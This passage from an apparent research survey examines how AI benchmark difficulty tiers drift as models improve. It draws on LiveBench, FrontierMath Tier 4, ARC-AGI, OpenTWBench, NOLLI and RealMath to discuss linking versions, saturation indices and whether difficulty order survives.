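Monthly updates are practical partly because programs generate many of the questions. For one task, a program inserts common misspellings into recent research abstracts, and the model has to restore the original text. Another program generates logic puzzles about people standing in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby. With three people there are 216 possible arrangements (six orders for each of the three attributes), and with five there are about 1.7 million.

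A setting such as the number of people controls the puzzle's size, but its effect on difficulty has to be measured. A model that can write and run its own search program may solve large puzzles as easily as small ones. Regeneration also works only where a program can produce the correct answer along with the question, which excludes most expert work. Its great strength is that a model can't have memorised answers to questions that did not exist when it was trained.

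*Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LiveBench 2.0 has seven suites, five of which test agentic work such as coding, research and using a web browser. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Neon led with 87.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at 84.9% each. The best score on the browser suite was 95.6%. These scores are well above LiveBench's original target of 30–70%, even though its makers had rebuilt it. New questions protect against leaked answers, but they keep a tier difficult only if they become harder as fast as models improve.

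### Targets set by two models

A tier can also be defined by a pair of models instead of a range of scores. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASK-E*, test how well a model can write mathematics questions at a given level, which they set with two "boundary" models. A question hits the target if exactly one of the two answers it correctly. One boundary model would not be enough, because the question writer could always use a trivial question if the model had to pass, or an impossible one if it had to fail.

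In each session, the question writer first tests both boundary models on four trial questions, receives a summary of their answers, and then writes a final question. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers the final question three times, and if all three answers agree, that answer becomes the answer key. The researchers used 20 boundary models, which gives 190 pairs, and ran each question writer ten times on every pair.

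The best writer, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, hit the target in 44.9% of sessions, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did so in 25.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one boundary model was small and the other large, and worst when both were strong. Makers of new benchmarks most need questions for two strong boundary models, which this method can't yet supply reliably.

The label "between model X and model Y" usefully identifies its reference models and is easy to renew. When models become too strong for the current targets, Pratt and colleagues can add stronger boundary models by editing a configuration file.

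However, a single split between a pair of boundary models is weak evidence of a question's difficulty. Each model answers only once, and a session counts as a success even if it is the weaker model that answers correctly. Two equally able models that each had a 50% chance on a question would split on it half the time. Anyone using this rule to assign tiers should run both models several times and require the stronger one to succeed more often.

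### Comparing scores across versions

The most serious objection to renewal is that it breaks comparison over time. LiveBench's top score rose from 64.7% to 87.4%, but the tasks changed too, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Renewal also affects the gaps between models. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, with two new benchmarks, three upgraded ones and three removed. It reported that the best model's lead over the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. Open-weight models may have fallen further behind, or the new tests may suit them less, and the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

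The usual reply is to freeze each version under its own version number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, for example, lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam among its "legacy" tests. Freezing preserves old scores but doesn't connect them to new ones, because testers rarely run new models on retired tests. Some items have to appear in both versions to connect the scores.

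Suppose that versions 1 and 2 of a benchmark each have 100 items and share 40 of them. The best model of 2024 scored 62% on version 1, and the best model of 2026 scored 56% on version 2, which looks like a decline. The scores can be split between the shared items and the items unique to each version. Assume that the items within each group are equally hard and that the one-parameter model from item response theory holds.

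| Items | Model of 2024 | Model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 shared | 50% | 80% |
| 60 in version 1 only | 70% | 90% (estimated) |
| 60 in version 2 only | 14% (estimated) | 40% |
| Version 1, total | 62% | 86% (estimated) |
| Version 2, total | 29% (estimated) | 56% |

On the shared items, the odds of success rose fourfold, from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%). In the one-parameter model, a gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item. The newer model's odds on the new items are 2:3 (40%), so the older model's would have been 1:6 (about 14%). The older model's odds on the old items were 7:3 (70%), so the newer model's would be 28:3 (about 90%). The newer model is therefore well ahead on both versions. With cut-offs at 30% and 70%, version 2 would have been difficult in 2024 and is medium in 2026.

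The link is reliable only if the shared items are. They are the oldest items in version 2, so their answers are the most likely to have leaked. If the true gain were twofold and leaks accounted for the rest, the older model would have scored 25% on the new items instead of 14%. There are also only forty shared items, so with one attempt at each, the 95% confidence interval for the fourfold gain runs from about 1.5 to about 11. Results from many models would narrow this interval.

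Rapid turnover adds to the problem. If LiveBench replaces a sixth of its questions every month, two versions three months apart share about half their questions, and two versions a year apart may share none. Linking versions with no shared questions would require a chain of intermediate versions, and each link would add error.

Unlike a student, an old model can take a new test without having learned anything since the last one. If the developer still offers the model, retesting it replaces the estimates in the table with measurements. White and colleagues planned to keep 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and test them on about 200 questions each month, for a monthly total of at most 10,000 answers. That seems like little work for a continuous record. Artificial Analysis instead publishes a Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale, so the main index can change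 without breaking the long-run comparison.

### The price of hard items

Linking is of little use if nobody can write the next version. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that this will become harder as models improve. In its model, the power of an item to tell leading models apart is

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z),$$

where $\theta$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best models and $z$ is the degree to which developers or their models already know the item, from 0 to 1. The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty equals ability. As $c$ rises, old items lose their power, and new ones have to be written near the new level.

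The paper then assumes that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. Hard items require people who know a field deeply, can judge cases that no rule covers, and understand how models fail. Hiring ten thousand writers with less expertise would mostly produce more easy and medium items. Faster progress therefore makes upkeep more expensive, because items become too easy sooner and each replacement costs more.

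The evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation and so stands to gain if they are scarce. Its records cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15–25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. Adjusted for field, credentials and experience, this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

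This shows that harder work pays more, but not that costs accelerate. For someone who normally earns $100 an hour, 28 points is an extra $28 an hour, which is hardly prohibitive. Costs could still rise steeply if each usable item took many more hours or if most drafts were too easy, but hourly pay doesn't measure either. The records also cover evaluation and training work in general, so they are weak evidence about the price of a benchmark question.

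*The Benchmark Ceiling* also attributes the shortage to private makers investing too little, because the maker of a good benchmark pays the whole cost while regulators, customers and rival developers share the benefit. The paper recommends public funding, with the questions in current use kept secret and the procedures for writing, checking and retiring them made public. For a renewed tier, this would mean publishing its definition, date and reference models but not its questions. Some testers already work partly this way, and tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of Artificial Analysis's new index.

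### Changing the format

Hard benchmarks may be expensive to make mainly because their makers have kept to one format. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes that format as text-only tasks that are easy to mark and that a human expert can complete in a few hours at most, but a model can't complete. The essay calls this format obsolete and recommends dropping at least one of its features.

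Writing hard test items that go beyond text can take little effort. Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. Writing this test took no rare expertise, which counts against the idea that only elite specialists can make hard items. But it may not stay hard for long, since the essay predicts that visual reasoning will keep improving quickly.

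Longer tasks are another option, such as a series of strategy games in which a model has to learn from earlier rounds, or writing a compiler as good as the ones that programmers use. Epoch AI is less optimistic about tests that simply fill a model's input with data. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one of these tests, while earlier models had scored less than 40%.

Benchmark makers could also set questions whose answers are hard to mark, and use judges from professions that already assess such work. The official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. The essay suggests extending this to law reviews, short-story contests and prizes for research papers. A tier would then depend on the standards of a particular set of judges, so benchmark makers would have to name the judges along with the date.

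The last proposal is to set tasks beyond human ability. Epoch AI has collected unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. Other benchmarks, such as AlgoTune, set optimisation tasks. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. A model can match the best human result on such a test without saturating it, and cut-offs at 30% and 70% don't apply to a speed-up that has no known maximum. A dated tier for AlgoTune would have to use the speed-up itself, measured against a named version of each program.

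## How long tiers set at release stay true

How often a tier needs renewing depends on how fast the top score moves between cut-offs. The one-parameter model from item response theory gives a rough estimate. Suppose all items in a benchmark are equally hard, guessing never helps, and the best model's ability grows by a steady 1.5 logits a year. With cut-offs at 30% and 70%, the benchmark becomes medium when the log-odds of the top score reach −0.85 and easy when they reach 0.85. The difference is 1.69 logits, so the benchmark stays medium for about 1.1 years.

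Items in a real benchmark vary in difficulty, which slows the rise. A better model gains little on items that earlier models already passed, or on items that are still far beyond it. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ logits, the total score rises along roughly the same S-shaped curve, stretched by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi\sigma^2}{8}}.$$

This approximation works best in the middle of the scale. For a standard deviation of 2 logits, the factor is 1.60. The best model must then improve by about 2.7 logits to go from 30% to 70%, which takes 1.8 years.

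How long a benchmark stays in the difficult tier depends on its top score at release. At the same pace and with equally hard items, a top score of 20% takes about four months to reach 30%, one of 5% takes 1.4 years, and one of 0.5% takes three years. This supports El Filali and Bedar's advice to launch with an accuracy between 0.1% and 10%.

The pace of 1.5 logits a year is the least certain number in the calculation. In the Rosetta Stone model, the log-odds of a benchmark's top score rise each year by 0.55 times the benchmark's slope, so this pace corresponds to a slope of about 2.7. Top scores rise faster on benchmarks with steeper slopes, and doubling the pace halves every lifetime given above.

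### A score band that lasted about six weeks

Benchmark makers rarely record when their difficulty target stopped being true. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records this for TW-Formosa-Bench, a set of four-option questions about everyday life in Taiwan. A language model drafted the questions from a community-written reference work. The researchers then tested seven open-weight models on 2,665 of them and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong.

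The researchers froze this pool of models on 24 August 2026 and published the list of models, the date and the selection rule. The pool's scores on the final questions ranged from 46.9% to 74.6%, with a median of about 54%. They had aimed for this range because they wanted scores near a typical pass mark.

By 14 October, 51 days later, the public leaderboard had 108 models. Twenty-two scored above the band, 29 inside it and 57 below it. The best score was 91.6%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the band held for about six weeks.

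Six weeks may overstate how long the band stayed accurate. The pool contained only open-weight models, and Google's Gemini models hold the top three places on the leaderboard. Strong commercial models were already on sale in August, so the band described the pool but may never have described the best models available. The six weeks partly reflect how long it took to test a stronger model. The best model in the pool scored 74.6%, so by the 30% and 70% cut-offs the benchmark was easy from the first day.

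### Testing the selection on a model left out of it

Huang and colleagues checked whether the selection had mainly lowered the scores of the models used to make it. They left out one model at a time, selected questions using the other six, and tested the omitted model on those questions. They report results for six of the seven models.

| Model left out | All 2,665 questions | Questions selected by the other six | Final 1,696 questions |
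|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% |

The difference between the last two columns is how much a model's score drops because it took part in the selection. It ranges from 0.8 points for Mistral to 6.0 for Llama. For each model, the final set contains everything the other six models selected, plus the questions that only that model failed. There were 17 such questions for Mistral and 191 for Llama, so Llama, the weakest model, lost the most.

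Huang and colleagues compared each left-out model with the average of the six models used to select the questions. The four weakest came within three points of that average, while Mistral scored 20.7 points above it, as expected from its lead on the full set. Nemotron and Gemma-3 swapped places in the ranking, although the paper reports that the ranking stayed the same everywhere. Only 0.2 points separate the two on the selected questions.

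The researchers removed the 969 questions that all seven models in the pool had passed. This could not change the ranking of those models, because each lost the same number of correct answers. Qwen3.8-27B is more informative because it had no part in the selection. It scored 72.0% on all the questions and 59.0% on the final set. A pool member with the same overall score would have got 56.0% on the final set, so being outside the pool added about three points.

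That bias is small, probably because the filter was mild. It kept any question that at least one of seven models failed. LongBench Pro's Extreme tier requires at least four failures among the five strongest models, so the same test would probably show a larger bias there.

### Two lifetimes

Huang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's calibration lifetime, which is how long the leading models' scores stay within the stated band, from its discriminative lifetime, which is how long it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They put the calibration lifetime of TW-Formosa-Bench at about six weeks and call its discriminative lifetime long, since scores in October still spanned 91 points. Some of the lowest scores came from models that did not answer in the required format. Among models that did, scores spanned 66 points.

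The benchmark's scores vary widely across the 108 models, but the best models score close together. Eight models scored above 85% and the best scored 91.6%, so the top five were within 6.6 points of each other. This gives a value of at least 0.42 on the saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues, which is close to 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable. The benchmark may still work well for choosing a small model to run on a laptop, but much less well for comparing flagship models.

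The makers also published the model pool's results on each question. Anyone can therefore use a newer pool to select a new set from the existing questions, as long as newer models still fail enough of them.

### Sixty benchmarks at one point in time

The 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied give a broader picture of how long benchmarks can distinguish between models. The benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-nine had a saturation index of 0.7 or more, which the study labels high, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more.

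Saturation was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, which was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues fitted all the factors together, however, age was one of the two most consistent predictors. Given the saturation rates in the two age groups, some benchmarks probably saturate very early and others last a long time.

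The study compared benchmarks of different ages and did not follow any one benchmark over time. It also left out benchmarks without an up-to-date leaderboard, and drew mostly on those that had appeared in at least five developers' reports. An old benchmark that saturated quickly and fell out of use would not be in the sample, so age may have a larger effect than the study found.

The other consistent predictor was size, with larger test sets having a lower index. This is partly built into the index, because more items mean a smaller standard error. For a benchmark with $n$ items, the squared standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models is

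$$\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores and $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default. The invented benchmark with 400 items and scores of 95% and 92% had an index of 0.86. With 40,000 items, its index would be 0.23. Adding items of the same kind can thus extend a benchmark's discriminative lifetime. It does nothing for the calibration lifetime, since the top score would cross 30% and 70% on the same dates.

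Keeping the test questions private seemed to make no difference. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to detect anything except a very large effect.

### Stable rankings, unstable bins

Akhtar and colleagues sorted benchmarks into five bins, from very low to very high saturation. To see how much the results depended on their choices, they recalculated the index using the top three models instead of the top five, and with $\alpha$ changed to 0, which ignores the number of items, and to 1, which counts every item in full.

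| Setting changed | Correlation with the original ranking | Benchmarks in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, yet in the last case only 11 of the 60 stayed in the same bin. For example, the invented benchmark with 400 items has an index of 0.86, which puts it in the high bin. With $\alpha=1$ its index is 0.05, which is low, and with $\alpha=0$ it is 0.99, which is very high. Changing $\alpha$ moves the index of every benchmark in the same direction, so their order can stay the same while their bins change.

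Akhtar and colleagues take the correlations as evidence that the underlying signal is stable, and note that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring bin. That is a fair reading for comparing how saturated benchmarks are. But because benchmarks changed bins when the settings changed, the count of "29 of 60" is largely a product of the settings. Raising $\alpha$ lowers the index of every benchmark with more than one item, so with $\alpha=1$ the count could only have been the same or smaller.

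Difficulty tiers have the same weakness, because they also cut a continuous scale at chosen points. A catalogue that prints the top score and its date next to the tier lets readers apply their own cut-offs.

### What happened to the hardest benchmarks

Benchmarks that started with very low scores give the clearest test of the drift calculation. FrontierMath's research-level tier, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 48 private problems. According to the Manifold prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best model on the day of the announcement was o4-mini, which scored 6.25%, or three problems.

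Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%. The model had also scored 13% in a separate run through its web app, but on a partly different set of problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which moved the benchmark into the medium tier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%.

The test changed after its release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that models got ten times as many tokens from November 2025, after more of them had begun to hit the limit. A new version followed in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, leaving 43, two of them public.

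The corrections could explain much of the jump from 38% to 98%. If all 19 affected problems were private and no model could pass them, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 18 of the 29 sound problems, or 62%. But the corrections can't explain the whole rise since o4-mini, because the three problems it solved would still be only 10% of the 29. By these figures, both versions of the benchmark were difficult in 2025, medium with GPT-5.4 Pro and easy with GPT-6 Astra.

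The ARC-AGI series provides three more histories. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games with no instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, gives the release scores for the third version and the competition results for the first. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 on the second version. ARC Prize's *Results* lists dated scores on all three up to November 2026.

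| Benchmark | Top score at or near release | Tier then | Latest top score | Tier now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% (2020) | difficult | 98.5% (November 2026) | easy |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | difficult | 95.8% (November 2026) | easy |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.25% (July 2025, version 1) | difficult | 98% (September 2026, version 2) | easy |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.50% (March 2026) | difficult | 79% (November 2026) | easy |
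| ARC-AGI-3, developers' settings | not used | none | 100% (November 2026) | easy |

The two ARC-AGI-1 scores come from different sets of private puzzles, and the first is the winning score from a competition held a year after the benchmark's release. The 79% for ARC-AGI-3 is Claude Fable 5.2's score, which Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

In 14 months, the log-odds of the top score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by 6.4, or about 5.5 a year. On ARC-AGI-2, they rose by 6.6 in 18 months, or 4.4 a year. These rates already reflect the spread of difficulty within each benchmark. At these rates, the top score would rise from 30% to 70% in about four or five months, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 years in the opening calculation.

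These rates may not apply to other benchmarks. The scores start and end near the edges of the scale, where one or two answers change the log-odds a lot. The tests are also famous, so developers have a strong incentive to do well on them. And if the makers chose items that models had failed, some of the rise would be expected even without better models, because some of those failures were chance.

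ARC-AGI-1 shows how uneven progress can be. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20%, using a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. Similar programs dominated for the next three years, and the 2024 winner reached 53.5%, a rise of only 0.4 logits a year since 2020. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the breakthrough that followed to models that reason at length before answering. A prediction of when the benchmark would become easy, based on the 2020–2024 pace, would have been off by years.

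Models may also have improved specifically at the format. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' training data included huge numbers of similar puzzles, by accident or by design. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's own code for matching numbers to colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Private puzzles give little protection against this if they closely resemble the public ones, so the foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public games.

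A new version of a benchmark can also restore its difficulty. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. According to the same post, GPT-6 Astra came last in OpenAI's own comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions. A model that has just made two benchmarks easy may therefore not raise the top score on a third.

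### When the set-up moves the tier

At its launch, ARC-AGI-3 seemed likely to stay difficult for a long time. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four leading models, scored 0.50%. The next releases did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Then GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on 9 July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. The benchmark left the difficult tier in four months. If its items were equally hard and the best model improved by 1.5 logits a year, a benchmark that starts at 0.5% should take three years to leave that tier.

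Scores after release depend on how one runs the test. The launch rules gave every model the same short instructions and no tools, and carried its written replies forward from one turn to the next. The foundation chose these rules to exclude help designed specially for these games. But many models also reason in a form that users can't see, and under these rules they lost that reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set-up that keeps this hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

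Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from two set-ups. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score on the same private games is 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The benchmark's tier is therefore medium or easy, depending on the set-up.

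Mixing scores from the two set-ups would make the medium tier appear to last only 40 days, from Claude Opus 5's score in July to GPT-6 Astra's 99.95% on 2 September. Claude Opus 5's score predates the second set-up, so it presumably came from the standard one. On the standard set-up alone, the benchmark was still medium in September and became easy by 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 appeared in the results, so the medium tier lasted at most three and a half months. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up, just above the threshold.

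The scoring formula matters as well, because ARC-AGI-3 does not report the share of games a model wins. For each level that a model completes, the score is the square of

$$\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions the model took}},$$

with the ratio capped at 1.15. Later levels count for more, and levels that the model fails to complete score zero. A model that finished every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%, and the benchmark would be difficult. At 1.8 times as many actions it would become medium, and below about 1.2 times it would be easy. For a model that can finish the games, the whole medium tier is a modest difference in efficiency.

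Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after models learned to finish the games. Because each newly understood game added close to full marks, scores could pass through the medium tier quickly.

Changes of set-up can also affect scores on ordinary question-and-answer tests. On one subject in the other half of OpenTWBench, which uses questions from Taiwan's national examinations, Huang and colleagues found that the same model scored 20.8% or 93.9% depending on how the software read its answers. The lower score came from searching free text for an option letter, and the higher one from telling the model to put its answer in a marked box. Under the threshold rule, the same questions would count as difficult with the first method and easy with the second.

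In another case, the instructions used the first character of a traditional Chinese counting sequence as the example answer. Mistral-Large-675B copied this style instead of answering A, B, C or D, and scored 58.2%, the lowest of the models tested. With clearer instructions it scored 83.9%, the highest. A different model lost only 17 of its 60,389 answers to this mistake. Because the fault affected models unequally, it changed the ranking as well as the top score.

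A dated tier should therefore name the benchmark version and the set-up along with the model. Makers may also have to renew tiers more often than they plan. ARC Prize intends to release a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year, but ARC-AGI-3 stopped being difficult after four months, so a label from March 2026 would be wrong for the remaining eight months of a one-year cycle.

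## Whether the order of difficulty survives when the levels do not

Even if a benchmark leaves the difficult tier within months, its items labeled hard may still be harder than those labeled easy. If so, the labels are still of some use. Someone testing a new model could start with the hard items, or try the easy ones first and skip the hard ones if the model fails. In Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 benchmarks, changing the settings moved most benchmarks to a different bin but hardly changed their order. Items might also keep their order when the models change.

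In the one-parameter model from item response theory, the order of difficulty must stay the same even as scores change, because a gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor. AI models may not follow this pattern if they improve more on some kinds of item than on others, so whether the order survives has to be tested.

### Puzzles tuned to one model

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly with program-generated puzzles. Its 15 puzzle types include Sudoku, Minesweeper and ciphers. Ten come in both English and Korean and five only in Korean, making 25 tasks. Each type has adjustable settings, such as how many cells of a Sudoku are already filled in. The researchers changed these settings until their reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored within 10 points of 75% on the Easy tier, 50% on Medium and 25% on Hard, with at least 10 points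 between neighbouring tiers. Each tier has 100 puzzles.

They then tested 15 other models. Three scored below 3% overall, too low to show any order, which left 12 models and 300 model-task pairs. Accuracy fell from Easy to Medium to Hard in 255 of these pairs (85%). If the tiers were unrelated to difficulty for these models, about 50 pairs would have shown this order by chance. Counting ties as agreement raises the share to 94%, leaving about 18 pairs that contradicted the order.

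Some of these models were far stronger than the reference model: GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9% across the tasks, while the reference model averaged 52.3%. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved in two of the Korean tasks. In Jamo Composition, a model splits Korean syllables into letters, shifts the first consonants along the alphabet and puts the syllables back together. In Kinship, it follows a conversation about a family photograph and picks the right Korean word for a relative from 26 options.

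| Task | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamo Composition | Gemini 3 Flash (reference) | 69 | 50 | 33 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 | 56 | 37 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 37 | 37 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 95 | 88 | 79 |
| Kinship | Gemini 3 Flash (reference) | 77 | 46 | 31 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 68 | 59 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 59 | 54 | 77 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 68 | 36 | 33 |

With cut-offs at 30% and 70%, all three tiers of Jamo Composition are easy for GPT-5.5, but their order of difficulty is unchanged. The spacing of its scores is also close to that of the one-parameter model, which predicts 94%, 88% and 78% if GPT-5.5 is 2 logits better at this task than the reference model. Each actual score is within a percentage point of its prediction.

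Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18 points higher on Hard Kinship puzzles than on Easy ones, a difference of nearly three standard errors. No gain in ability can explain this reversal, but the way the puzzles were tuned may. Easy puzzles have chains of four or five family relations and 15 irrelevant remarks, while Hard ones have chains of only two or three but 112 irrelevant remarks. Hard puzzles also depend more often on close relatives whose titles are easy to confuse. A model that ignored the irrelevant remarks and knew the titles well might find the Hard puzzles easier because their chains are shorter. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that the tiers differ in several ways at once.

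The order of difficulty also becomes less clear when a model gets nearly everything right, because a few errors then determine which tier looks hardest. GPT-5.5 averaged 95.3% across the three tiers of the English cipher task, so it must have solved at least 86% of the Hard puzzles, whereas the reference model fell from 75% on Easy to 23% on Hard.

### Changing the reference model and the items

The order of difficulty might depend on the choice of Gemini 3 Flash as the reference model. To test this, Choi and colleagues retuned four tasks to Qwen3.5-27B and again to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then ran all three models on each of the eight resulting sets. The order held for every model on every set except the Korean cipher task tuned to DeepSeek.

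| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reference) | 73% | 60% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 95% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11% | 18% | 0% |

Qwen's scores are so low that the inversion in their order means little. The Medium column is more informative, because the same puzzles are of medium difficulty for one model, nearly trivial for another and very hard for the third. These models date from roughly the same period, so a tier's difficulty can differ between models even without years of progress separating them.

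One of the seven successes is weaker evidence than the others. Qwen had solved none of the original Korean ciphers, so no mix of them could have given it an Easy tier. The researchers added puzzles that only required reversing a string of text. These made up 80% of the Easy tier, 54% of the Medium tier and 27% of the Hard tier, so almost any model that can reverse text will score in the intended order, regardless of how well it solves ciphers.

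To check whether the order of difficulty came from the settings or only from the particular puzzles, the researchers also generated 50 new puzzles per tier for eight tasks and gave them to Gemini 3 Flash. The order held in all eight tasks, and 20 of the 24 tiers stayed within their target range. The other four missed by at most 7 percentage points, about one standard error for 50 puzzles at a 50% pass rate. Someone who suspects that the published puzzles have leaked could therefore generate new ones and keep the tiers, at least for these tasks.

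### Size as a guide to order

Ordering puzzles by size would need no models, but it would not reproduce NOLLI's difficulty tiers, even though puzzle designers often assume that bigger puzzles are harder. An obvious measure of size grew from Easy to Hard in only 8 of the 15 puzzle types, and in five it stayed the same or changed unevenly. Every Sudoku has a 9×9 grid, for example, but the Easy ones start with 41 cells filled in and the Hard ones with 33.

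In the other two types, Kinship and the English cipher, size shrank as difficulty rose. In Kinship, the chains of relations became shorter while the reference model's accuracy fell from 77% to 31%. In the English cipher, the answers shrank from 20–24 letters to 6–10 while the layers of encryption increased from one to two.

These counts partly reflect which settings the researchers chose to change. They show only that size is a poor guide to difficulty when other features vary too; a larger Sudoku may still be harder if nothing else changes. This is a problem for grading ordinary benchmark items by length or number of steps, because those items also differ in many other ways that nobody has controlled.

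### Labels made with weaker models

A catalogue's old labels come from weaker models than the ones people now want to test. *RealMath* reproduces this situation on a small scale by taking its labels from four older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Questions that all four failed are Hard, and those that most of them passed are Easy. *RealMath* then examines how stronger models performed in each tier.

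On 633 questions from mathematics papers, OpenAI's o3 scored 97.5% on Easy, 81.4% on Medium and 27.9% on Hard. On 111 questions from computer science papers, it scored 31.2% on Hard, but it did better on Medium (75%) than on Easy (71.4%). The benchmark's makers attribute this reversal to the tiers' different sizes, and the arithmetic supports their explanation. Only about 14 of the computer science questions were Easy and about 20 were Medium, so o3 answered 10 out of 14 correctly on Easy and 15 out of 20 on Medium. One more correct answer on Easy would have raised that score to 78.6% and restored the order.

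The order of the tiers describes average scores and is less informative about single questions. If we pick one Easy and one Hard question at random and o3 gets exactly one right, the scores above imply that it will be the Easy one about 99% of the time in mathematics but about 85% of the time in computer science. The labels are good enough for building a harder subset, but less reliable for predicting whether a model will pass a particular question.

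### Whether people and models share an order

Difficulty labels made by people would be especially useful if they ranked items in the same order for models, since people could assign them before any model had tried the items. In the largest comparison, by Kordi and colleagues, most human measures had little relation to difficulty for models. On ARC, which had the richest set of these measures, even experts' ratings of questions as easy, medium or hard were only weakly related to how difficult models found them. A few unusual models are unlikely to explain this, because the comparison used thousands of models on each benchmark, from 4,354 on BIG-Bench Hard to 5,870 on GSM8K.

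In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, the step-based difficulty labels on the Indian financial regulation questions did little better than chance at ordering the questions by difficulty. Only 3 of the 12 models scored lower at each harder level, and about 2 would do so if the labels were unrelated to difficulty. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may not count, because the paper attributes its decline to a strict text-matching rule that marked many good answers wrong.

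Llama 3.3-70B showed the largest inversion, scoring 79.4% on easy questions, 85.2% on medium ones and 90.6% on hard ones. The paper's explanation is that hard questions usually involve a chain of amendments to several regulations, but the text states each link explicitly, while medium questions more often depend on one subtle qualifying clause. The chain looks harder when difficulty is judged by the number of steps, but it may be easier for a model that keeps track of long texts.

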